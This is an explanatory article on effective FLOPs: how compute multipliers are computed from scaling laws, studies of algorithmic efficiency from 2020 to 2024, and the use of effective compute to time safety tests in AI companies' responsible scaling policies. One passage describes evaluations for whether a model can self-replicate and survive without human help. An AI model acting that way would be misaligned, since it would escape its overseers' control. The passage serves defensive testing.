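# Effective FLOPs: measuring new AI architectures against a reference model, and their use in responsible scaling policies

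## What effective FLOPs measure and how to calculate them

Effective FLOPs, also called effective compute, measure how much training computation an older design, the reference model, would have needed to match a new AI model's score on a given test. The measure accounts for both the computation used to train the new model and how efficiently its developer used it. If a company trains a new model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the reference model would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ to do as well, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴. Dividing this by the operations actually performed gives a compute multiplier of 4, which research papers mostly call the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers first made such comparisons to track how fast training methods were improving. From 2023, AI companies also used them to decide when a model was due for new safety tests.

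Two models trained with the same number of operations can have different abilities, so a plain count of operations is an incomplete guide. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of Gopher and Chinchilla, two language models that the AI company DeepMind trained with the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Chinchilla had only 70 billion but trained on four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher. That gain came from the training recipe, but a better architecture, meaning how a model's parameters are arranged and combined, can have the same effect.

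The measure's use in safety grew out of responsible scaling policies, which are companies' published rules linking their models' capabilities to required tests and safeguards. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the idea from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when the developer should stop deploying or enlarging its models until those protections improve. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first version in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) describes the current one as a voluntary framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version paired each capability level with required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Thorough safety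 tests take a lot of work, so a company with such a policy needs an easier way to tell when a model has changed enough to be tested again, and effective compute was one candidate.

### Operations, loss and scaling laws

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates this at about six FLOPs per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Two of the six are used to make a prediction, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters. By this rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, an example from *FLOP, FLOPs,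 FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to these units.

The rule has exceptions that matter when comparing two models with different architectures. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count towards its FLOP count. Very long inputs require computation that the rule leaves out. A new architecture may also add its own operations, and omitting them would make it look more efficient than it is.

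Hardware speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on AI regulation, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in a week. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOPs would therefore take a week on about 5,300 of these chips, and longer in practice, because real workloads almost never sustain the rated speed.

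Researchers usually compare the results of training language models by measuring each model's loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text it did not see in training. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.70 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 15, as a geometric average, and a loss of 2.57 means about 1 in 13.

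A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to training compute for one architecture and recipe. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a small power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%. Later versions add a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no amount of training removes that part of the loss. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write the curve as

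L(C) = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here C is the training compute, E is the floor, and C₀ is a base amount of compute that the researcher picks. A is the height of the curve above the floor at C₀, and the exponent γ sets how quickly the curve approaches the floor as compute grows. Such curves have often held over many orders of magnitude, which is why developers can use small runs to predict the results of large ones. But they are only fits to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the slope can differ between experimental regimes and treats the law as a local model.

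### The calculation

With a scaling law for the reference model in hand, the calculation is short.

1. Choose a reference model (an architecture together with its training recipe), a test, and the scale at which to make the comparison, meaning an amount of training compute.
2. Train the reference at several compute budgets, score each run on the test, and fit a curve through the results.
3. Score the new model on the same test.
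4. Find the point at which the reference's curve reaches the new model's score, and read off the compute there. This is the new model's effective compute. Dividing it by the new model's actual training compute gives the multiplier.

The second step takes the most work. The curve should show the reference's best performance at each budget, which depends on how the developer splits that budget between parameters and training text. *ArchSpace* (2026), which sets out a standard procedure for testing new language-model architectures, uses five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and fits separate curves for the baseline and the proposed design. Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, also need tuning for each design. Chen and colleagues tuned a separate recipe for every architecture they compared, because the wrong settings at larger sizes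 produce a worse curve. If a researcher tunes the new model more carefully than the reference, the multiplier will partly reflect the difference in tuning.

The following example uses invented numbers. Let the reference model's curve be

L = 1.7 + 2.0 × (C/10²¹)^(−0.1)

At 10²⁴ FLOPs the ratio C/10²¹ is 1,000. Raising 1,000 to the power −0.1 gives about 0.50, so the reference reaches a loss of about 2.70. A developer now trains a new architecture with the same 10²⁴ FLOPs and measures a loss of 2.573. To find how much compute the reference would have needed for that, solve the equation for C:

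C = 10²¹ × (2.0 / (L − 1.7))¹⁰

With L = 2.573, the bracketed term is 2.0/0.873, or about 2.29, and its tenth power is close to 4,000. The reference model would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is the new model's effective compute. The compute multiplier is 4.

The new model's fourfold multiplier comes from a loss only about 5% lower. The tenth power in the inverted formula turns a small difference in loss into a large difference in compute. It also magnifies measurement errors. If the measured loss had been 2.563 instead of 2.573, the multiplier would have been about 4.5. Real curves behave similarly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) inverts the curve from the Chinchilla study to get C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5. By that formula, reducing the loss from 2.00 to 1.95 takes about three times the compute. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*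 (2026), which proposes a change to the standard architecture, reports a training loss 2.7% lower at the largest size tested. Averaged over four sizes, the standard design needed 1.58 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

The inversion can also fail outright. In the example, no amount of compute takes the reference model to a loss of 1.7 or below, so effective compute would be undefined for a new model that scored 1.65. Gundlach and colleagues note the same difficulty for any method whose performance levels off. A milder problem is that the answer may lie beyond the largest run used to fit the curve, which makes it an extrapolation. This happens easily when the new model is among the largest ever trained. Extrapolation can be accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a model with eight times the largest compute in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted line. But a developer who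 has not made such a check is assuming that the curve continues to hold.

If the developer in the example had rented twice as many chips, training would have taken about half as long, but the actual and effective FLOPs would have stayed the same. Replacing the reference architecture with the new one left the actual FLOPs at 10²⁴ and raised the effective FLOPs to 4 × 10²⁴. No computer performed the additional 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which are the extra compute the reference model would have needed to match the new one. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues for keeping hardware and software efficiency gains out of the definition of compute, since otherwise the baseline moves each time an engineer finds a more efficient way to do the same work.

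### The reference, the test and the scale

Effective compute is a model's actual compute multiplied by a ratio that compares the model with a named reference. Choosing a different reference, test or scale in the first step may give a different result for the same model, so effective compute is not a fixed property of the model like its number of parameters. It is easy to mistake for one because it has the same unit as actual compute.

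The multiplier depends on the choice of reference. Suppose that, in the invented example, the developer had used a still older design with the curve L = 1.7 + 2.4 × (C/10²¹)^(−0.1). This design would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to reach 2.573, so the multiplier would have been 25 instead of 4, even though the new model was the same. Gundlach and colleagues show that real baselines can also give very different multipliers. They estimate that mixture-of-experts designs have a multiplier of about 2 when the reference is an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The same models have a far larger multiplier when the reference is the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, because the multiplier then includes the gain from moving from LSTMs to transformers.

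The choice of test matters because an improvement rarely helps equally with everything. When Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs did as well on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. A test of short passages would have hidden most of the difference. Even when the score is loss, results are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, divided into tokens the same way.

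The choice of test affects the measured gain even more for post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or better prompting. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step can raise its score on a mathematics benchmark without improving its loss on ordinary text, so the gain may be large on one test and absent on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues calculated compute-equivalent gains for these enhancements on particular tasks and benchmarks in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They looked for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement outperformed a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute to estimate the gain.

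Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between measuring loss and using benchmarks of specific abilities. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks measure this more directly, but their scores can jump suddenly, which makes it harder to fit a curve to them. An effective-compute figure therefore seems only as informative about risk as the test it is based on, even if the arithmetic is precise.

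The least obvious choice is the amount of compute at which to measure the multiplier. If the new architecture's curve has the same floor and exponent as the reference's, the multiplier is the same at every amount of compute, and the improvement is called scale-invariant. The new design in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) comes close to this case, with a multiplier between 1.13 and 1.29 over a standard mixture-of-experts model and no trend across the four sizes tested. If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with compute. Chen and colleagues found that a transformer that grows deeper during training had a multiplier over a standard transformer of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. Any single multiplier for that architecture would be accurate only near one amount of compute, so that amount needs to be reported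 with it.

Stated in full, the hypothetical result is therefore that the new model has a compute multiplier of 4 over the reference, on loss for a particular held-out text, at 10²⁴ FLOPs. People seldom give this much detail. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Thomas Larsen complained that people who use effective FLOPs often don't specify which benchmark, what scale or methods from what date they mean, and that the companies' scaling policies were no clearer.

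## 2020 to early 2024: the first measurements of efficiency against an older baseline

Researchers first measured effective compute to find out how much of AI's progress since 2012 came from better methods rather than more computation. The earliest measurements counted the operations that newer models needed to match an older model's score. This method is simple and needs no fitted curve, but it only works for scores the older model could reach. By 2024 researchers had turned to fitting statistical models to hundreds of published results, which covered more AI systems but required stronger assumptions.

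### AlexNet as the baseline

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet as their baseline. The success of this 2012 image classifier set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The copy they trained reached 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They set this score as the target, trained a series of newer classifiers from scratch, and recorded how many passes through the training set each needed to match it. To get each model's training compute, they multiplied that number by the images in one pass and the operations for one training image.

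EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, reached the target with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The required compute thus halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

The savings came from needing fewer passes through the data and using fewer operations per pass, in proportions that differed between designs. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. ShuffleNet, an earlier design, had a 21-fold gain, mostly because it used 5.5 times fewer operations per pass, with the rest coming from fewer passes. Some famous models showed no gain by this measure. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it took more compute to reach any given level of accuracy.

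The figure of 44 depends on some fairly arbitrary training settings, even though every run in the comparison is real. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8% after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. They also found that lowering the learning rate more smoothly often made the newer models look two to four times more efficient, while barely affecting their final accuracy.

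They made rougher comparisons for other tasks, mostly from published figures. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later classifier, fell 10-fold in about four years, nearly the same pace. Efficiency improved much faster in translation, where a transformer from 2017 matched Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, with 61 times less compute.

### Combining efficiency with growth in compute

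The 44-fold gain means that the same result took 44 times fewer operations. Hernandez and Brown also combined efficiency gains with the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. An earlier analysis by Amodei and Hernandez had found that this compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018, efficiency on the AlexNet target had improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called the effective compute available to the largest experiments.

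Their chart of this estimate has a logarithmic vertical axis, so trends that multiply together can be stacked. It splits the 300,000-fold growth in actual compute into a part from better hardware, which they assume followed Moore's law, and a much larger part from higher spending and running more chips in parallel. The third component is the algorithmic gain. With the chart, people could compare research and spending in one unit, and later researchers kept the idea.

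Hernandez and Brown interpreted the product by imagining a 2012 model scaled up until it matched 2018 capabilities. The scaling could involve more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team from 2012 could have achieved with a large budget, but dropped the idea because no one could observe the result.

Multiplying the two figures is also valid only if methods improved as much for the largest AI projects as for small image classifiers, an assumption they could not check. They measured the 25-fold gain on the classifiers, at a level of accuracy that was six years old. The 300,000-fold growth describes the largest projects of 2018, such as AlphaZero, which plays board games. Multiplying them therefore treats the efficiency gain as the same across different tasks and a huge range of scale. They described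 this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

They thought that 25 was more likely too low than too high. One reason was the faster progress in translation. Another was that a fixed target leaves out the work that made the target reachable. They gave the example of DQN, an early system that learned to play video games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used, or far more. No one would pay for such an experiment, so this kind of gain never appears in a comparison of actual runs. For such cases they recommended using a scaling law to estimate how much compute an older design would have needed.

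### LSTMs against transformers

Kaplan and colleagues had published scaling laws for language models a few months earlier, along with a comparison of two architectures, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the transformer. An LSTM keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates at each token, and it can use information from earlier in the passage only if that memory still holds it. A transformer can use the earlier tokens directly. At each position, an operation called attention weights all earlier tokens by relevance and combines information from them. Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips.

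Kaplan and colleagues plotted each model's loss against its number of parameters. Small LSTMs and transformers had similar losses, but the transformers' advantage grew with model size. This seems to be because the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of a passage, while the transformers' kept improving through all 1,024 tokens they could read. A larger LSTM is still limited by how much it can carry forward from earlier tokens, so it benefits less from its size.

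On their fitted curve for transformers, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. An LSTM whose loss is 5% higher than a same-sized transformer's therefore performs like a transformer about half its size. If its loss is 10% higher, it performs like a transformer less than a third its size. When the gap in loss grows with scale, the transformer's advantage in parameter efficiency grows too.

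However, this is a ratio of parameters, not compute. The plot was good evidence that the two architectures scale differently, but it gave no estimate of effective compute.

The same paper also converts loss to compute for transformers alone. About 22% more compute makes up for a 1% higher loss, which follows from the exponent of 0.05, since 1.01 to the power of 20 is about 1.22. Kaplan and colleagues used this conversion to show that the shape of a transformer matters little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. By the same conversion, a 3% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. Changes within one architecture may therefore save much less compute than a change of architecture, at least at large scale.

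### From a single target to a fitted trend

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, returned to image classifiers and criticized the use of a fixed performance target, because the measured rate of progress depends on which target is chosen. An old design can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, so a new design saves little compute and progress looks slower. If the target is close to the best current performance, the old design may need vastly more compute or never reach it, which makes the saving look enormous.

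They illustrated this with estimates for several targets, here using "top-1" accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess. AlexNet scored about 63% on this measure. The required compute halved every 7.7 months for a target of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80%, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88%. The last figure is hard to take seriously as a rate of progress because it mainly reflects how far 88% was beyond the reach of older designs.

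To avoid choosing a target, they fitted a regression to published results. They drew on an extended dataset of 124 computer-vision models, recording each model's accuracy on ImageNet, its training compute, the number of training images and its year. In their model, accuracy depends on an effective compute budget and an effective data budget. Effective compute enters in logarithms:

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

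The coefficient c measures the benefit of more operations in a given year, while b measures the benefit of a later year with the same number of operations, which is how the model represents better algorithms. Their ratio converts time into compute. With the estimates of 0.159 for b and 0.154 for c, one year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8, or one doubling every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data, the average doubling time was 8.95 months.

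The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Algorithms multiply effective compute by about ten each year at the short end, and by about 1.4 at the long end. The study is good evidence that algorithms improved quickly, but the usually quoted figure of nine months is the middle of a very wide range.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the small number of early models in the data. There were too few results to estimate each year separately, so the regression assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against taking their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

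They give two reasons why their doubling time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The first is Hernandez and Brown's low accuracy target. This probably cannot explain the whole difference, because the newer study's estimate for a target slightly below AlexNet's accuracy is already under eight months. The second is that retraining old models with modern software gives them the benefit of later improvements, such as faster libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips. This seems a weaker reason when counting operations, since a faster library performs the same operations in less time. A more basic difference is that Hernandez and Brown retrained a dozen or so designs under similar settings, while the newer study compared models as their developers had published them, each at its own scale and with its own tuning.

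In the regression, better algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the improvement in accuracy between two models, and more compute for roughly 30% to 55%, depending on which models were compared. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute in the later ones.

### Converting post-training enhancements into compute

All of these studies looked at the main training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues applied the same idea to techniques developers use after that run. Each technique had results on its own benchmarks, and a ten-point gain on a mathematics test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on a quiz of facts, so they converted the gains into training compute. They used the usual calculation, with the unenhanced model as the reference.

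They relied entirely on other researchers' published results. When a small model with the enhancement outperformed a larger model without it, the ratio of the two models' training compute gave a lower bound on the gain.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, which its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, and the fine-tuning added only about 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. GPT-3 used more than 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on these tests was more than 20-fold. On question answering, Toolformer outperformed the smaller OPT-66B, which took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, for a gain of more than 7-fold.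 On translation it did not improve significantly, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

Other techniques varied just as much between benchmarks:

| Technique | Benchmarks with a large gain | Benchmarks with a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving similar text from a database | 43 on WikiText-103 (predicting Wikipedia text) | Almost none on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) |
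| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding) | About 2 on a test of everyday physics |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 67 on a letter-joining puzzle | About 9 on GSM8K (school mathematics), less on some other tests |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | More than 67 on MATH (competition mathematics) | About 5 on GSM8K |
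| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | More than 3,900 on following instructions | None on many standard language benchmarks |

A gain of 20 on one benchmark is therefore not evidence that the model is as capable overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. More training tends to improve a model at most things, whereas a calculator only helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues also point out that developers may choose benchmarks that make their technique look good. The gain of 3,900 is an extreme case, because the fine-tuning aimed to increase human approval, which the test also measured.

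Where no suitable pair of models existed, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, one technique for checking mathematical solutions step by step raised a score by about 8 percentage points. Without the technique, a model with about 200 times more pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they put the gain at 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8. The same assumption sometimes produced absurd results, such as a gain of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark for the model fine-tuned on scientific papers when it generated many answers and submitted the most common one. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. If more training hardly raises the score on a test, almost any other improvement will look equivalent to a huge increase in training compute.

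The lower bounds also have problems. Toolformer and GPT-3 belong to different model families, so differences in their training data and recipes affect the ratio. The definition also assumes that developers trained each model as efficiently as possible for its budget, which was rarely true in these comparisons. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any individual estimate, but thought the estimates together showed the typical size of the benefit. Most techniques gave a gain of more than 5 on some benchmark.

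The measure also leaves out the computation needed to run the enhanced model. Step-by-step reasoning can make an answer ten times longer, and generating and rating 100 candidate solutions takes about 200 times as much computation as producing one. Some of the apparent gain in training compute therefore comes from extra computation each time the model is used.

These results mattered for safety because fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, so a model could become much better at a task while its count of training FLOPs stayed nearly the same. Someone other than the developer could also make the improvement after release. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a safety buffer by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one thought to be dangerous.

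### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the regression approach, previously used for images, to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard tests, two made from Wikipedia articles and the third Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They needed each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text, and about 231 of the models had all four. To keep any one paper from having too much influence, the main analysis used no more than three models from each.

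They started from the scaling law of the Chinchilla study, which separates the effects of model size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, and the other two terms are the errors that remain because the model and its training data are finite. They then replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow each year:

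N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The growth rates g_N and g_D represent better algorithms, which make a model from a later year behave as if it had more parameters (N) and more training text (D) than it did. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates.

The formula assumes that effective compute grows by the same factor every year from 2013 to 2022, regardless of the model's size. Real progress comes in separate inventions, some large and most small, but the fitted trend spreads their gains evenly over the period. Ho and colleagues could therefore estimate an average rate over many years, but not the value of most individual inventions or the pace in any particular year.

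Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In the March 2024 preprint, their preferred version gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). In the NeurIPS paper later that year, they revised this to 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), and the median across versions of the model was 7.5 months. Both papers summarise the result as a halving of the required compute about every eight months, a rate that Anthropic later used to estimate the speed of AI progress.

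The fit determined the total gain reasonably well, but it was much less clear how much came from better use of parameters and how much from better use of data. The preprint's central estimates imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters only about once in twelve years, but neither rate was statistically significant on its own. Attributing more of the progress to parameters and less to data hardly changed the quality of the fit. Better text would also show up as better use of data, so the estimate covers improvements in data quality as well as in algorithms.

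Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct check, similar to the fixed target of 2020. They looked at how much compute later models had used to reach about the same loss as a well-known model. The required compute halved every 5.9 months when the target was GPT-2's loss, every 6.9 months for Gopher's, and every 14.9 months for that of Megatron-LM, another large language model. These figures are of the same order as the main estimate, which gives it some support, but they vary by a factor of 2.5 depending only on the choice of target.

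Ho and colleagues treated the transformer as an exception to the steady trend, adding a term that lowers every transformer's loss by a constant proportion. The preprint put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The conference version gives 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, and estimates that this equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Both figures are for models trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues say this study found a 60-fold gain from the transformer, but that number appears to be Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold result for translation, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example. The results don't conflict, since Hernandez and Brown's compares two particular translation systems, while Ho and colleagues' averages over 103 transformers and 127 other language models. The study may also have underestimated the transformer's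 advantage, which is greatest on long passages, because it did not control for length.

The study's best-known result is that algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, if the estimated trend held throughout. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the whole dataset.) The figure comes from doubling every 7.5 months for nine years, or 14.4 times. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. They combined it with roughly million-fold growth in actual compute to suggest that effective compute grew 22-billion-fold, with more of the growth coming from actual compute than from algorithms.

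Compounding over nine years makes the estimated gain very sensitive to the doubling time. The same calculation gives about 7,400 with the preprint's preferred estimate of 8.4 months and about 210,000 with the conference version's 6.1 months. The interval across all versions of the model runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months. A doubling time of 22.5 months would give only a 28-fold gain, and one of 1.7 months would give a gain of about 10¹⁹, though Ho and colleagues doubted such short doubling times.

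The estimates are also uncertain because language models became larger and better designed over the same years. A regression cannot easily separate the two effects, and may attribute to time some gains that came from scale. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this, and also tested versions of their model in which the scaling exponents change over time, so that the efficiency gain is larger at some scales than at others. These versions predicted the held-out results almost as well as the preferred one. The data were therefore compatible with a steady, scale-invariant gain but could not rule out a scale-dependent one, and this possibility became the basis of a later challenge to the 22,000-fold figure.

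No pair of models in the dataset showed a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000. To observe one, someone in 2014 would have had to train a model with an amount of compute that nobody was then using for language. Ho and colleagues warned that some recent inventions might bring little or no benefit in small models, and that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient at small scales. They found no compelling evidence that an extremely small model combining all the modern methods could match the performance of a much larger one.

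## 2023 and 2024: AI companies time their safety tests by effective compute

The efficiency studies applied effective compute to existing models. In September 2023, AI companies also began using it during training to decide when a model had improved enough to need new safety tests. Anthropic was first, and set a test for every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI chose a twofold rise in December 2023, and Google DeepMind chose a sixfold rise in May 2024.

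### The problem of when to test

A company that promises to stop at a certain level of capability has to notice when its model is approaching that level. METR, then called ARC Evals, listed procedures for promptly catching early warning signs as one of the five parts of a good scaling policy. It also worried about constant false alarms, and was unsure whether anyone could yet build tests that avoided them without missing real warning signs.

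Testing only finished models would catch some dangers too late. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of possessing one. Someone might steal the weights, which are the trained model's parameters, and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore committed to having stronger security in place before it trained a model that needed it, so it had to know during training how close the model was to needing that security.

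But a company can't run thorough tests all the time. Anthropic expected them to be very time-consuming, since testers would probably have to fine-tune the model first. Its plans for testing whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help illustrate the work involved. Testers first train the model to use a computer well and to comply with requests, because a refusal could hide an ability. They then give it tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, with up to ten tries at each and a budget of about $1,000 per try. Someone reads the transcripts to check that the test set-up didn't cause the failures. For the policy's five example tasks, the computation alone could cost $50,000.

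The company therefore needs an easy way to tell when the expensive tests are due. Testing on a fixed schedule is the simplest option, but how much a model changes in a month depends on how heavily it is trained. Actual FLOPs are easy to count during a run, but the count doesn't reflect improvements in methods. In the discussion under Larsen's post, one reader asked why companies did not just use actual FLOPs. The reply was that a large algorithmic improvement could make one model much more capable than another with the same count, and that thresholds should track the risks as closely as possible.

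The companies gave similar reasons. OpenAI (2023) said it avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because capabilities could rise dramatically without much more scale, for example through algorithmic improvements. Anthropic kept the name but defined scaling to include algorithmic improvements as well as extra compute.

Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as bigger training runs, and a developer can track it during training because measuring an unfinished model's loss takes little time or compute. The developer compares that loss with the reference model's curve and starts the thorough tests when the loss falls to a set level. On the invented curve from the earlier example, a model with 10²⁴ effective FLOPs has a loss of about 2.70. If that was the last model tested and tests are required after every fourfold rise in effective compute, the next test is due when the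 loss reaches 2.57.

### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. It would also reach ASL-3 if post-training techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training could give it these abilities. Anthropic wrote its testing rule to detect a model approaching ASL-3 before it reached that level.

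Anthropic roughly defined a model's effective compute as the compute its training would have required without any advances in pretraining or fine-tuning methods. The company would estimate this by tracking how the model's capabilities scaled, for example using cross-entropy loss on a test set, which is the loss used in scaling laws for language models. This is the usual calculation with Anthropic's older methods as the reference, but the company did not specify which older methods, as critics soon pointed out.

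Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, because a trigger based on loss would miss any improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar techniques that left the loss unchanged.

A model could still become dangerous between two tests. To prevent this, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a capability level somewhat below the one it was worried about. It aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, meaning that a model at that lower level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic later dropped the 6x figure.

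Suppose the alarm level is 10²⁵ effective FLOPs, so the danger level is 6 × 10²⁵. In the worst case, the company tests a model just before it reaches 10²⁵, and the test doesn't trigger the alarm. The next test, due after a fourfold rise, comes just below 4 × 10²⁵ and does trigger it. The model would then still need 1.5 times its effective compute to reach the danger level. If the earlier test had come at 5 × 10²⁴, the next would come at 2 × 10²⁵, when the model would still need 3 times its effective compute to reach that level.

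Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during the tests. The time testers have depends on the speed of training. If a run uses the same chips and methods throughout, its effective compute grows roughly in proportion to time. If such a run took 60 days to reach 4 × 10²⁵, the testers would have about 30 days before it reached 6 × 10²⁵. With twice as many chips, they would have about 15 days.

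The scheme also needs an accurate measurement of loss. On the invented curve, multiplying 10²⁴ effective FLOPs by four lowers the loss from 2.70 to 2.57, and multiplying by six lowers it to 2.54. If the measured loss were a little over 1% too high, a sixfold rise would look like a fourfold one, and the company would start its tests when the model was already at the danger level. The same would happen if the reference curve were wrong by that much, which is a real possibility when the new model is larger than any used to fit the curve.

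Measuring effective compute is better than counting actual FLOPs when the company changes its architecture. Suppose the last model tested used the reference architecture and 10²⁴ FLOPs. The company then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train a model with a new architecture, which has a compute multiplier of 2. The new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁴, so a test is due, although actual compute has only doubled. If the company had waited for actual compute to rise fourfold, effective compute would have risen eightfold before the test. This is more than the 6x buffer, so if one model tested just below the alarm level, the next model tested could be past the danger level.

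This example assumes the multiplier is the same at both sizes. If the new architecture's advantage grows with scale, a multiplier measured in small experiments will be too low for the large run, and the test will come late. Comparing the large run's own loss with the reference curve avoids this problem, as long as the curve is reliable at that scale.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months on average. At that pace, better methods alone would take about 16 months to raise effective compute fourfold. Larger training runs would therefore probably have triggered most tests, with better methods making them happen sooner.

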